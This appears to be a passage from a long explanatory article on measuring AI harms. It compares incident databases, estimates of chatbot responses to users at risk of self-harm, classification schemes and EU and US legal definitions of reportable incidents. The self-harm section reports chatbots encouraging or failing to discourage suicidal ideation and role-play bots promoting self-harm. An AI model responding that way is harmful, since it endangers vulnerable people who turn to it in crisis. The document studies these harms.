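| Incidents | 600 | 57 |
| How Ledford selected them | Automatic "workers" label | Search terms, then reading |
| Place | United States only | Whole database |
| Period | January 2023 to August 2024 | Whole database |
| Harms that had not yet happened | Included, 35% of the total | Excluded |

Ledford's figures allow a partial correction. Excluding the 35% that the monitor marked as future threats reduces the 600 to 390. Comparing those 390 with all 126 search results from the AI Incident Database, instead of comparing the 600 with the 57 that passed Ledford's reading, lowers the ratio from more than ten to one to about three to one. Adjusting for place and period would raise the ratio, because the smaller set had more countries and years to draw on. Neither ratio shows how much more harm to workers the monitor detects.

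The "workers" label is also unreliable. Ledford found that it covered both people whose jobs AI might replace and people who build AI systems. On December 1, 2026, the OECD monitor applied it to two South Korean actors after fake photographs showed them as a couple. The monitor gave the label "general public" to a fake image, from the same day, of an Egyptian actress in poor health. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for ranking AI harms by severity, argues more broadly that the monitor often records the people affected inconsistently, especially in complex cases, because its software extracts these labels from news stories.

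The set of 57 also has weaknesses. It could include an incident only if at least one report contained one of the seven search terms. Some terms were much more reliable than others at identifying labour incidents. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, compared with 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation". A researcher who used different search terms, or defined work differently, would have assembled a different set.

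Ledford collected the 600 three months before the OECD changed its classifier, so they would be difficult to reproduce today. Their distribution across industries partly reflected what journalists found interesting. Incidents involving workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had brought heavy coverage, and 70% of those were future threats. A labour ministry that used the monitor to decide where to send inspectors might start with film studios and overlook warehouses. Ledford concluded that neither source was detailed or reliable enough to guide policy on protecting workers.

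### Two series that rise together

Despite these differences, Stanford HAI observes that both databases show "a consistent and sharp increase". This agreement makes it less likely that the rise comes only from a few energetic volunteers at the AI Incident Database or from the OECD's new classifier, so something that affects both series has probably grown.

Changes in the counts could come from changes in AI use or press attention rather than in the harm from each use. Both databases rely mainly on news reports, and Mengesha and colleagues think the databases' sources overlap substantially, so a change in what newspapers cover would affect both counts. Agreement between the series is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between, say, news reports and hospital records.

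The OECD describes the trend differently on two of its pages. Its overview page, *AI Incidents*, refers to an "exponential increase", while the front page of its monitor notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true. If AI events in the news triple while incidents double, the share falls by a third.

The falling share suggests that much of the rise in the monthly count accompanies a general growth in AI news. It does not show that AI has become safer. The denominator includes news about product launches, investments and political speeches, none of which measures how much people use AI. More coverage of a boom in AI stocks could lower the percentage even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

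The same caution applies to trends in particular harms. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme can lose share even as its number of incidents grows. Privacy violations, for example, could increase every year and still appear to decline if reports of deepfakes grew faster.

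## One question counted several ways: chatbots and self-harm

Even a single harm can be counted in several ways. In *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, a version of the framework paper cited earlier, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compared how chatbots responded to people at risk of suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 2025. In a preprint dated May 8, 2026, they concluded that the risk per user in the United States was rising. In a later revision covering the same country and years, they concluded that the risk per conversation was falling.

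### The question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues build every question from a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. They compare the format to one doctors use to frame clinical questions. Subjects can be people, conversations or AI systems, so there can be several valid questions about a single harm.

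The table gives the May question in its original wording and the revised one as the later estimates define it.

| Part | May preprint | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | People living in the United States | Conversations between chatbots and US users |
| Opportunity | Who use conversational AI systems for emotional support | That include signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| Risk event | "receive responses that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal ideation or self-harm" | That contain an undesired response |
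| Timeframe | Calendar year | Calendar year |

In the May version, the denominator was the number of Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, which Mengesha and colleagues estimated at 64 million in 2024 and 88 million in 2025. They had no survey of emotional support, so they used survey data on people who turn to ChatGPT for entertainment or to learn new things. The revised version uses the number of conversations instead, 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

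In an August 2026 study described by epocrates, a medical reference service, other researchers propose separating these kinds of use into three tiers: crisis conversations, requests for clinical help, and broad emotional or interpersonal use. The May denominator is closest to the third tier and the revised one to the first.

### Database entries and composite narratives

Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find relevant incidents by checking whether each entry matched the subject and the risk event. They also used it to estimate how many harms each entry represented. In a small check on chatbot incidents, the model agreed with human assessors about as well as they agreed with one another.

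The revised search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The model's harm count for these entries rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Two composite narratives account for almost all of the increase.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 975* concerns at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors. The entry is based on one news story, CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, about research by Graphika, a company that studies online communities. According to CyberScoop, the 10,000 were chatbots advertised as sexualised minors, and self-harm chatbots were a separate group. Graphika's *Character Flaws* states the finding more broadly, adding chatbots "engaging in harmful role-play". Either way, the figure counts chatbots, and nobody knows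 how many conversations about self-harm they had.

The other composite, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, records OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. The incident is dated October 27, 2025, the day OpenAI published the estimate. The estimate counts people in distress and does not show how many of them received a harmful response. If OpenAI had not published the figure, the database would probably have shown far less harm for 2025.

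The totals are consistent with the model having assigned 10,000 harms to the first composite and up to 100,000 to the second, which would leave between 14 and 25 for everything else.

The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and composites, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, with harm counts of one and four.

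The cleaned figures are more meaningful than the 77, but they are probably too low. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) is one entry covering seven lawsuits. If each concerns a different person and the allegations are true, that entry alone represents more harm than the cleaned count for the whole year. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), dated a day earlier, also draws on several lawsuits. Including both entries could count some people twice, and discarding both as composites could leave some people out.

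### Estimating conversations

Few conversations with a chatbot ever reach a newspaper, so Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the harm without the databases. The calculation has four steps:

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. They filled the gaps by assuming steady growth.
2. About 18% of those users are in the United States, and ChatGPT receives roughly 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. Scaling up for the other products gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
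3. They assumed that 0.15% of users have a relevant conversation in any given week. Over each year, this came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They multiplied by the share of conversations with an undesired response, which they set at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The results were 2.4 million for 2024 and 4 million for 2025.

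| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Harm count assigned to those matches | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | × 5,007 to × 55,013 |
| Matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases left after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
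| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The last row divides estimated harm by exposure, which gives 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.60 for 2024 and 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33 for 2025. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the rate changed by a factor of 1.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.56 when calculated from the unrounded figures. Mengesha and colleagues correctly conclude that the rate fell, but they print this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55. That fraction equals about 1.76, which would mean that the rate had risen by about three quarters.

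By these estimates, the number of conversations with an undesired response rose by two thirds, but the rate per relevant conversation fell by 44%. A person in crisis was less likely to get a bad response in 2025, but many more people in crisis were using chatbots.

The yearly totals also don't show that the weekly number rose and then fell. In January 2024, the inputs give 34 million × 0.15% × 60%, or about 30,600 undesired conversations a week. In December 2025, they give 243 million × 0.15% × 8%, or about 29,200. In between, the weekly number would have peaked at roughly 140,000 in July 2025, just before the assumed share of undesired responses dropped. Total harm was therefore higher in 2025 than in 2024, even though the weekly number ended slightly below where it started. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a spike and reversal within a period.

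### How much rests on OpenAI's figures

The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the same share would now be at least 1.35 million people worldwide. OpenAI warns that its detection produces false alarms, and that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can alter the estimate considerably.

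OpenAI published the 0.15% figure once, in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years. An error in the figure would change the totals but not the rate, because the error would affect harm and exposure equally.

The rate depends on the share of undesired responses. The figure of 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% that Mengesha and colleagues assumed, based on OpenAI's results for GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no figures for earlier models, although people were using them in early 2024.

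OpenAI measured these shares on deliberately difficult conversations and cautions that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high. A response counts as "undesired" if it does not fully meet OpenAI's standard, which is a much lower threshold than encouraging self-harm. Clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

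If the test conversations exaggerated the problem equally in both years, the trend would remain. But the size of the improvement is also uncertain. A drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, whereas OpenAI's clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. Using the 52% figure for every month from August 2025 would raise the total for 2025 to about 5 million and the rate to about 0.42. The rate would still fall, but by 30% instead of 44%.

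Applying OpenAI's results to other companies is a further assumption. By late 2025, more than a third of the estimated use was on other companies' products, and by May 2026 Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second largest. If OpenAI's competitors had not improved from 60%, the rate for 2025 would again be about 0.42. The fall is therefore fairly robust to either change, though both calculations keep the assumed starting point of 60%.

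Indirect measures of exposure are common in this field. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues use the "stars" that programmers give to open-source tools on the website GitHub. OpenAI's figures are closer to the behaviour in question, but outsiders cannot check them.

### Trajectories and probabilities

Mengesha and colleagues turn the two trends into four classes, which they call trajectories. If either trend is too uncertain, the question is "unclassifiable".

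| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: needs targeted measures |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating: needs close monitoring | Receding: current strategy can continue |

The May version classified chatbots and self-harm as escalating. Matches in the OECD monitor had risen from eight to 55, while the estimated number of users had grown by only about 40%. The revision used the estimate of conversations instead of the count of monitor entries and classified the same harm as mitigating.

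The revised result is more credible, because the May comparison treated a surge in database entries as a surge in harm, although many were duplicates or composites. But the word "mitigating" can mislead, because a harm can fall into this class while its total keeps growing. Mengesha and colleagues tell readers to consult the underlying estimates as well.

They also give probabilities for the revised result: 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. To calculate these, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, so the 4 million undesired conversations in 2025 have a 95% range of 2 million to 8 million. A computer then drew random values from such ranges and classified each combination.

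The 58.6% is lower than the probability that the rate fell, because Mengesha and colleagues reduce the weight of all four trajectories according to how uncertain the direction is. Under these assumptions, the rate falls in roughly 85% of the random draws and rises in 15%. The difference between the two, about 70%, is shared among the four trajectories, and the rest becomes "unclassifiable".

The error factors are rough judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. With a factor of three for harm instead of two, the same formula gives about 39% for mitigating and 49% for unclassifiable. But the simulation overstates the uncertainty in one respect, because it draws harm and exposure independently even though the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a share. A mistake in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the rate.

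### Counting deaths, or only teenagers

If the risk event were a death, the estimate of 4 million conversations would be of little use, because no source shows how often an undesired response leads to one. Only the individual cases would remain as evidence, and some of those for 2025 may involve non-fatal self-harm. The method's rule against drawing a trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either year would also exclude the cleaned OECD data, which contain one case for 2024.

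Even the direction of a trend would depend on whether the statistic counts cases or people harmed. One case per 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and three per 12 million in 2025 are the same rate, 0.25 per million. Counting people harmed raises the 2025 rate to 0.33 per million, because four people were counted as harmed that year. One more case in 2024 would have doubled that year's rate.

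The total number of suicides could serve as an upper limit on deaths linked to chatbots, but the United States has tens of thousands a year. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, and this one would span about four. They also argue that a full analysis should consider net harm, and a count of deaths linked to chatbots would leave out any that a chatbot helped prevent.

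Most of the widely reported deaths in which chatbots allegedly played a role involve teenagers, but the 0.15% covers users of all ages. Many teenagers also use platforms such as Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and tend to agree with the user. Character.AI had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's figures may not show how such platforms differ, and suggest analysing teenagers separately.

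Surveys provide part of the denominator. One in eight American adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots for mental health advice, with the highest use among those aged 18 to 21, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) also studied how common and how frequent such use is. Neither measure isolates conversations about suicide, and the one-in-eight figure includes young adults, so it can't be used as a rate for teenagers alone.

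The numerator is even less reliable. The incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* all involve minors, but they cover many kinds of harm and include credible risks as well as actual harm. The OECD monitor supplied 86% of them, and the AI Incident Database less than 4%. A count limited to teenagers would therefore depend heavily on the OECD monitor, in which Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates and composites.

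They give the example of a question about teenagers and completed suicides, which would produce few full matches and many partial ones. Their software flags such a question as possibly "overspecified", and they suggest revising it. A broader question may be easier to answer, but a regulator deciding on protections for minors still needs an answer to the narrow one. Companies could supply much of that answer by publishing the share of relevant conversations and undesired responses by age group.

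## How harm taxonomies change what the data appear to show

To compare incidents as different as self-harm involving chatbots, car crashes, deepfake scams and wrongful arrests, researchers have to sort them into categories, and the choice of categories affects which problem looks largest. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorted a random sample of 200 entries in the AI Incident Database by how the harm came about. The largest category, with 89 incidents, was AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and bias. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 generative AI incidents from the same database and from AIAAIC by cause. The largest category, with 198 incidents, was malicious use. Hoffmann's result suggests spending money on better testing, while the second study's suggests spending it on catching scammers.

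Some of this difference comes from the categories. Li and colleagues split technical failures into several causes, such as hallucination (56 incidents), and group all deliberate harm as malicious use. Hoffmann groups technical failures together and divides deliberate harm into three categories, so each of the three is less likely to rank first. But even if Li and colleagues had combined all failures of development and evaluation (118 incidents) with those due to poor training data (25), the total would be at most 143, well below the 198 for malicious use. The choice of incidents therefore matters too. Li and colleagues leave out driverless cars, face recognition and other systems that can do serious harm without anyone intending it.

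### The main schemes

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the scheme used by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Under its first test, an incident counts as an AI harm only if a person, organisation, place or thing experienced harm, or a reasonable chance of it, as a direct result of how an AI system behaved. A driverless metro train's collision with a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not count, because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check and the train's AI was not involved.

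The scheme then separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. Nobody can directly observe intangible harm, such as discrimination or the loss of privacy, although its consequences may be visible.

CSET also distinguishes harm "events", which definitely happened, from harm "issues", which nearly happened or reasonably could. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. If the car injures a pedestrian, that is an event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, which CSET treats as a kind of issue. If the junction is empty, it is an issue but not a near miss. Editors of the AI Incident Database count Uber's cars running red lights as a near harm, but under CSET's rules the classification would depend on whether a pedestrian was crossing and whether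 the car injured them.

CSET used a narrower version of the scheme for the AI Incident Database. Its tangible harms are injury (even scraped skin), financial loss and physical damage. Its intangible harms are harmful content such as hate speech, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Psychological harm and privacy have no category of their own. It also doesn't separate intangible harms that happened from those that might, because news reports seldom contain enough detail. A chart of harms that definitely occurred could therefore include only tangible ones, and would omit discrimination however common it was.

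The MIT AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies. The domain taxonomy sorts cases by type of risk, such as discrimination and toxicity, misinformation or malicious use. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the problem arose before or after deployment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the repository's designers had risks in mind rather than incidents. One consequence, which Mylius (2025) describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, is that the domains include no specific category for physical harm, financial loss or property damage. A chart of the seven domains therefore could not show deaths as the leading harm, even in a year with many fatal crashes.

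Annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy record what a system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically. News stories rarely explain the technical cause, so annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and save their reasoning with the relevant passage. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy is a poor fit for incidents with no technical failure, such as a deepfake made to deceive voters. A ranking of causes based on the taxonomy would leave out much of what Li and colleagues count as malicious use.

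Li and colleagues, who built on AIAAIC's harm taxonomy, list its broad areas as physical and psychological wellbeing, human rights and civil liberties, political and economic structures, society and culture, and the environment. AIAAIC's taxonomy treats privacy violations as a specific harm under one of these areas. Li and colleagues made privacy and security a broad category, so a chart of the broad categories shows privacy in its own bar, even when the incidents are the same.

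### One scandal in several charts

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's risk model treated a second nationality as a sign of possible fraud. The authority stopped payments to thousands of families. Many of them fell into debt, and many children ended up in foster care. The table shows where the case would appear under each scheme. It also includes Hoffmann's categories and those of *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which sorts incidents by the kind of victim. Hoffmann and Frase chose the CSET categories for this case. The other classifications are interpretations of each scheme's definitions, not official labels.

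| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Where the case would appear |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Kind of harm | Financial loss; unequal treatment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Kind of risk | Discrimination and toxicity |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause, intent and timing | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | Technical cause | Bias, probably marked "potential" |
| AIAAIC | Harm to people and society | Human rights and civil liberties; psychological harm |
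| Hoffmann | How the harm came about | AI failure, perhaps with a failure of human oversight |
| Richards and colleagues | Kind of victim | Members of the public; vulnerable individuals |

In a chart based on CSET's categories, the scandal would add to the total for financial loss. In a chart of MIT domains, it would count as discrimination, and the families' debts would not appear. The causal label is debatable because people chose to treat nationality as a risk factor, or at least allowed the model to do so. An annotator who gave that choice more weight could reasonably name humans as the cause, which would move the case from machine error to human error in a chart comparing the two. The removal of children from their families, perhaps the worst consequence, would at most count as a violation of rights or as psychological harm.

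A category's name can also give readers little idea of the incidents in it. Li and colleagues labelled some incidents with both "human rights and civil liberties" and "hallucination", and all but one of these involved false AI-generated material in court. If editors added the roughly 870 court decisions from 2025 in Charlotin's collection and labelled them the same way, human rights would become the largest category of harm in this dataset, ahead of the current largest, autonomy, which includes impersonation and applies to at most 499 incidents. Most of the incidents labelled as human rights harms would then involve lawyers or litigants citing cases that don't exist.

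### How much of the database has labels

Human annotators have never applied any of these taxonomies to the whole AI Incident Database. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels and 188 with Goals, Methods, and Failures labels, out of more than 750. CSET did not select its incidents at random, so Hoffmann later drew a random sample to check whether the six categories still fitted. CSET developed and applied its taxonomy between June 2022 and June 2024, so its labels cannot cover any of the 362 incidents from 2025. Percentages based on CSET's labels therefore apply only to an older and somewhat arbitrary part of the database.

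Rankings can change even among the labelled incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show incidents by sector, first for all annotated incidents and then for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. The table gives the seven most common sectors.

| Sector | All annotated incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
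| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Wholesale and retail | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| All sectors, including those not listed | 268 | 174 | 65% |

Entertainment has the second most incidents among all those annotated, but transport overtakes it once CSET's test is applied. The test removes more than half of the education incidents but only two from law enforcement. The database's notes suggest that entertainment may fall because its systems seldom involve physical objects and people expect less truth from them. Some rankings stay the same after the test. Information and communication still leads by a wide margin, and race is still the most common basis for unequal treatment, though its count falls from 43 incidents to 37.

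CSET's definition covers intangible harm and harm that might happen as well as tangible harm, so probably far fewer than 174 incidents involved somebody verifiably losing money, being injured or having property damaged. It would be wrong to report 174 as the number of people hurt by AI, because the figure counts incidents, and an incident can be included without anyone having been hurt.

A language model can label far more incidents than people can. Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, used Anthropic's Claude to classify the full database in 2025. He told TIME that combining so many technologies without a common structure makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns". His tool worked in two stages:

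1. Claude read all the reports on an incident, summarised it, identified the harms and assigned the MIT categories.
2. In a separate request, Claude rated the severity of each harm from structured information alone. Mylius withheld the reports' commentary at this stage because it had led to mistakes.

The results appear in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. A language model has applied a taxonomy across the full database, so Sidhu and colleagues' statement that nobody has done this is true only of labeling by people.

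Complete labelling makes the shares more representative of the database, but not of harm in the world. Hoffmann suspects that the database contains too few cases of integration harm, in which a system works as intended but still hurts people. One example is scheduling software at Starbucks that kept changing workers' shifts at short notice. If few newspapers report such cases, even a perfect classifier will find few of them in the database.

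### How often annotators agree

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed their work. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than tangible harm, and that they identified death most consistently. In one disputed case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed much of the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others might argue that it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress.

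Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced these disagreements but did not remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Annotators also disagree more about some categories than others. A strict team and a lenient team would probably report about the same number of deaths but quite different amounts of discrimination, so the ratio between the two would depend on which team labeled the incidents.

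Language models have similar difficulties. From spot checks, Mylius estimated that the model's severity rating might differ from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Differences were more common when the rating depended on the wording of a report than when the harm was reported as a number. The tracker's current scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, so a two-point difference could move an incident from the lowest level to the middle one.

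Errors of this size can badly distort a count of severe incidents, because severe incidents are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 incidents are truly severe and that the model wrongly rates 5% of the other 950 as severe. That adds about 48 false cases and nearly doubles the count of severe incidents, while reducing the count of milder ones by only 5%. Policymakers are most interested in severe incidents, but they should trust those counts less than the counts of milder ones.

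According to the AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, the current tool, which the company Arcola AI runs, agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. Without an agreement rate, it is hard to judge how reliable the tool is. If two experts agreed on only 60% of incidents, the tool could match that rate and still contradict the consensus on 40%. The tracker recommends treating patterns in the data as indicative and checking them with further analysis.

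Annotators can also agree fully because they follow the same debatable rule. Two members of Li's team coded the incidents and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. When a report did not show whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to put down a dog, they assumed the dog need not have died. They also recorded at most the two most severe harms per incident, judging severity partly by the size of the group affected.

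The last rule may have influenced one of the study's main findings, that most harm from generative AI falls on people who were not using it. When an incident had more than two harms, harm to a community or society took priority over harm to a single user. The finding is still plausible, since the victim of a deepfake is rarely the person who made it. Li and colleagues contrast it with a study of 639 AI incidents by Velázquez and colleagues, who found that most harm fell on the people using the systems, and they attribute the difference to generative AI. But the technology may not explain all of the difference, because the studies also used different methods. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents.

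### Where one category ends and another begins

One uncertain boundary between categories can affect how a large share of incidents is classified. Hoffmann separates "harm by design", in which developers build a system to do harm, from "misuse", in which users do harm with an ordinary system. Fake nude images of real people count as harm by design if they come from an app made to produce them, and as misuse if they come from a general image generator. In 48 of the 200 sampled incidents, Hoffmann could not tell which category applied because outsiders did not know what system the culprit had used.

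Those 48 incidents are 24% of the sample, and their classification affects policy. A ban on purpose-built apps could do a lot of good if most of the incidents involve such apps, but if most involve misuse of general models, the developers of those models need better safeguards. A chart that put all 48 in one of these categories would seem to settle the question without any new evidence. Hoffmann avoids this by giving them a separate colour.

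Hoffmann had to make a similar choice when it was unclear whether developers had intended a harm or failed to foresee it, and assumed that it was unintentional. This is fair to the companies involved, but it raises the share of harm classified as unintentional, and Hoffmann's finding that most incidents are unintentional depends partly on this assumption.

Categories can also overlap. The OECD's 14 themes of news coverage mix technologies (synthetic media), groups of victims (child safety) and methods (cyberattacks). A fake sexual image of a schoolgirl could reasonably belong under synthetic media, child safety or privacy. A rise in one theme may therefore reflect a change in how reporters or software describe such cases.

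The OECD found that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. Rankings based on a short period are especially unreliable because a theme may lead one quarter's chart and almost disappear from the next. When the OECD describes some risks as "gaining visibility relative to others", it is referring to news coverage, not to how much harm occurs.

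### Using several taxonomies together

Sidhu and colleagues consider competing taxonomies much less of a problem than competing legal definitions. A company needs to know whether the law requires it to report an incident, so regulators eventually have to reconcile their definitions. Taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. In the Dutch case, an official working out compensation needs to know how much money people lost, an equality body needs to know who lost it and why, and an engineer wants to know what was wrong with the model.

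The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes the CSET, MIT, and Goals, Methods, and Failures schemes, and the people who contributed each scheme are responsible for it. The AI Incident Tracker lets users regroup the same incidents. They can look only at severe cases, compare discrimination caused by people with that caused by AI, or count incidents in the EU AI Act's higher risk classes. A problem that ranks near the top under several reasonable schemes is less likely to rank there because of the choice of categories, though press coverage may still explain its position.

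The disadvantage is that a campaigner or a company can pick the chart that best suits its case. Hoffmann and Frase propose that organisations adapt a common framework to their own needs and document every definition they change, so that others can see where two sets of results are comparable. This would make it easier to notice when someone has chosen a convenient chart, though it wouldn't stop them from doing so.

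Taxonomies also have to change as the technology does. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on the AI methods of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other", but that each revision makes new figures harder to compare with old ones. The tracker's harm scale began with ten categories based on CSET's and has since gained psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation. The original scale had no obvious category for a person's emotional dependence on a chatbot, so the low number of such cases in an old chart is poor evidence of how common they were.

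Automated classification makes a taxonomy easier to revise, because a model can reread every old incident under the new categories. Mylius gives this as one of the main reasons for building the tool. But the tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, and a newer model may classify the same incident differently under the same taxonomy. To separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new categories, researchers would need to run the old and new models on the same incidents with the same categories.

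Classifying incidents by victim as well as by type of harm can reveal additional patterns. Richards and colleagues classified 962 incidents by who suffered the harm and examined the 48 in which a developer, deployer or other party had publicly responded. They found tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post. A chart of harm types would not reveal this, because it would count a company's losses to a deepfake and a pensioner's under the same heading of financial loss.

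## Which events the law counts as reportable

Legal definitions of reportable events matter more to developers than any database's categories, because a company that misreads one may break the law. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident", while California and New York each define a "critical safety incident". All three definitions are narrower than those the databases use. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the main AI laws don't define the general term "incident".

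### How the EU definition differs from the OECD's

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of four kinds of harm. These closely resemble the harms on the OECD's list, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the EU wants its reporting to align with initiatives such as the OECD's monitor. But small differences in wording mean that the Act excludes many events the OECD's definition covers.

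| Part of the definition | OECD incident | EU serious incident | What the EU wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Event, circumstance or series of events | Incident or malfunctioning | Continuing circumstances are harder to include |
| AI's role | Development, use or malfunction of one or more systems | Incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system" | No mention of harm during development |
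| Causal link | "directly or indirectly leads to" | The same | Nothing |
| People | Injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Excludes minor injuries |
| Infrastructure | Disruption | "serious and irreversible disruption" | Excludes failures that engineers can put right |
| Rights | Violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Covers only EU law and doesn't name labour or intellectual property rights |
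| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment | Excludes minor damage and omits communities |

The word "irreversible" probably excludes the most events. If an AI error cut off a city's electricity for a day, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible. The blackout might still be reportable if someone died or lost valuable property.

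The EU definition omits harm to communities, which matters most for hate speech and disinformation because they can harm a group without injuring any one member. To count, such cases have to qualify as breaches of fundamental rights. That category is the only one of the four without the word "serious", so on a plain reading even one unlawful rejection of a job applicant might qualify.

The European Commission proposed a narrower reading in its draft guidance on Article 73 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), only significant, large-scale violations of rights would count. The job applicant's case would then not qualify, but a biased hiring tool used on thousands of people might.

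The draft is otherwise broad. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. An indirect causal link is enough, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. A doctor's harmful decision could therefore count if it relied on a faulty AI analysis.

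DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of terms that the Act leaves undefined or vague. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multi-agent AI incidents* criticizes the draft for assuming one system, one failure and one cause. If several companies' trading agents reacted to one another and caused a crash, each provider could argue that its own system had worked normally.

The Commission opened a consultation on the draft in 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one. The stricter reading of the rights category is therefore still uncertain.

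### Who has to report, and from when

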